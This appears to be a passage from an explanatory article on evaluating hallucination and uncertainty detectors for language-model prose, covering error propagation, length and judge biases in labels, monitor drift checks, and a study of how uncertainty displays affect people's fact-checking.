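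**Errors in earlier text.** To test whether early errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues changed letters in the models' own DNA answers and had the models write the next letter again. Replacing correct letters with wrong ones lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting wrong letters raised it by 12 points. The overall share of correct letters mattered about twice as much as the share among the last ten. Earlier errors had this effect even though each correct letter depends only on the input, not on the letters before it.

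Longer answers were less accurate even when the share of earlier errors stayed the same, but 95 percent of the drop in accuracy occurred within the first 67 letters.

### What exact tasks can show about factual prose

SALT removes two of the main difficulties of factual prose. Each task has only one correct wording, so a harmless choice between "later" and "then" can't lower a probability. The prompt also contains everything the model needs apart from general skills, whereas writing a biography requires facts learned in training. If token probabilities rank small units poorly even when wording doesn't vary, we shouldn't expect them to do well on single facts in prose. But the rule that works best on SALT may not work best when wording varies.

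The causes of later errors may differ too. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes the decline in accuracy over long factual texts mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned. Missing knowledge was also the usual source of the first error in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues. SALT's result on corrupted text shows that errors can spread, but it doesn't show how much of the decline in accuracy over a biography comes from that spread.

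Amit and colleagues checked whether the rules ranked in the same order on SALT as on two other tests, neither of which uses factual prose. For AIME, a mathematics competition, the line-level rank correlation was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for calibration error. For MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the agreement was weak. SALT is therefore good for checking a program for errors and studying unit size, but a team that monitors biographies needs labelled biographies to choose its rule.

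### When scores and labels both depend on length

Outside exact tasks, the labels can favour one kind of rule. Suppose half of the answers in a test are short and half are long, and half of each group are correct. Length then doesn't predict errors, so its AUROC is 0.5. Suppose also that the labelling method marks 40 percent of the correct long answers as wrong because their extra words don't match a short reference answer. With these labels, a rule that simply assigns more risk to longer answers has an AUROC of 0.60, and one that assigns less risk to them has an AUROC of 0.40.

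Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty scores on four datasets with four models, and labelled the same answers with seven methods. Changing the labelling method changed which score appeared best. Answer length did about as well as several established scores when labels were based on word overlap or similarity of meaning, but ranked last when language models judged the answers.

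The researchers also had four people label each of 450 answers. The language-model judges matched these labels best, while the usual versions of the word-overlap methods often matched them poorly. ROUGE-L F1, a common overlap measure, gave lower marks to longer answers. The probability of a whole answer also falls with length, so using ROUGE-L F1 made that probability look better at detecting errors than it was. Santilli and colleagues prove that any property that affects both the uncertainty scores and the labelling errors can distort a comparison in this way.

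Longer answers can also contain more actual errors. In RAGTruth, which human annotators labelled, the share of Llama 2 13B answers with an error rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth to 85 percent in the longest. Agnimo and colleagues found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any uncertainty score they tested. But when they compared only answers of similar length, the average AUROC of length was between 0.54 and 0.57. A team should therefore test its rules within groups of answers of similar length, whether the relation comes from the labels or from the answers, although correcting for length can't repair biased labels.

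### Errors made by model judges

Random labelling errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Amit and colleagues derive the size of the effect for a test with equal numbers of right and wrong items. If a share r of the labels is wrong at random and the true AUROC is A, the expected result is

$$\text{measured AUROC} \approx A - r\,(2A-1).$$

With 10 percent wrong labels, an AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.75 appears as 0.70. The better rule still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04.

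However, a judge may make one kind of mistake much more often than another. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched human labels for 95.3 percent of 1,853 answers. Of the 87 disagreements, 83 were correct answers that GPT-5 mini had marked as wrong, and four were wrong answers that it had accepted. About one in eleven of the answers it marked as wrong was correct.

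One cause is a reference answer that is too short. If the reference for a question about Marsh gives only her year of birth, a judge may reject an answer that adds the correct city. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines this problem with seven judges and reports that even leading models could behave very differently when given the same instructions. It recommends counting information missing from the reference as wrong only if it is false or contradicts the reference.

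A judge may also make the same mistakes as the detector under test. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), when the labels came from language models, detectors that were also built on language models looked better than they really were. When the labelling errors fell on easy examples instead, the detectors looked worse.

A second judge is a helpful check on the first. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced their judge with a Qwen model, it marked fewer long answers as wrong, but the comparison between scores hardly changed because the answers stayed in nearly the same order of quality. Agreement between two judges can't reveal mistakes they share, so people should also relabel random samples of high-risk and low-risk claims. If the judge rejects correct claims much more often in the high-risk sample, its labels are inflating the AUROC.

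### Signs of failure in use

A rule can pass its test and still fail later or on other material. These four failures need regular checks:

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Confident repeated errors | Readers report errors that raised no alarm, often the same ones | Verify a random sample of unflagged claims against an outside source |
| Alarms on rare names | Many false alarms involve little-known people or places | Compare false alarm rates for correct claims with rare and common names |
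| Drift after a model update | The share of flagged claims jumps | Run the same prompts through both models and label the new answers |
| A threshold tuned on another subject | The share of flagged claims varies widely between subjects | Label about 100 correct claims on the new subject and count the alarms |

**Confident repeated errors.** Models can make confident mistakes when they choose famous names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports tests on multiple-choice questions whose options were names. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however well known the chosen name was, but accuracy fell from 45 percent for the least popular choices to 3 percent for the most popular.

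Token probabilities can't reveal such an error, and sampling more answers may only repeat it. Checking unflagged claims at least shows how common these errors are. If 60 randomly chosen unflagged claims contain no errors, the error rate among all unflagged claims is probably below 5 percent.

Some of the extra alarms a rule raises on rare names are justified, because models know less about obscure subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Llama 3 8B was right in 5 percent of cases for the least popular subjects and 52 percent for the most popular. A check for unjustified alarms therefore has to use only correct claims.

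If the false alarm rates differ, the team can calibrate the two groups separately or add popularity to the rule. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that adding popularity to a model's confidence raised AUROC from 0.839 to 0.877, while refitting the confidence without popularity gave only 0.840. However, adding popularity may assign even higher risk to rare names, so the team should repeat the check afterwards.

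A model update can change which rule works best as well as the right threshold. On RAGTruth, for example, two of the scores that worked best on Mistral 7B's answers did worse than answer length on Llama 2 13B's answers. The team should compare all its candidate rules again on the new model's answers before recalibrating the old rule.

If a monitor's threshold was tuned on another subject, its false alarm rate can be checked on 100 correct claims from the new subject. If the claims come from separate answers and the rate is still 5 percent, the monitor will flag ten or more of them less than 3 percent of the time. A count that high is therefore a good reason to recalibrate.

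A new kind of task may also need a new rule. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming, and found that how well they worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

### How displays affect people's checking

An accurate score helps only if people use it well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, presented in June 2026, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested how the level of detail affects readers. They gave 192 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer written by GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

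The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. One showed no uncertainty, and another showed a single score for the whole answer. A third showed a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The last coloured individual words by their token probabilities.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Claim and arguments | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
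| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Gave the correct answer | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Colouring words made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. Agreement rose from 83 to 89 percent when the AI was right, but also from 52 to 57 percent when it was wrong. Some participants found the colours useful for deciding what to check, while others called them distracting.

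The diagram didn't increase agreement, but it reduced checking. Link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. Participants may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking the facts. Both the diagram and the single score for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but the single score had no significant effect on agreement or checking. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

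The experiment can't show that the level of detail alone caused these effects. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model how confident it was, and the displays also looked different. The researchers left the scores uncalibrated to reflect current systems, so better-calibrated scores might have helped people more. The questions were also hard for people without medical training, even with web access.

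A team can test its own display by planting known errors in some answers and counting how many of those errors readers find with and without the display. The team should count the errors found in flagged and unflagged claims separately, because a display can draw attention to the flagged claims while making readers less careful with the rest.
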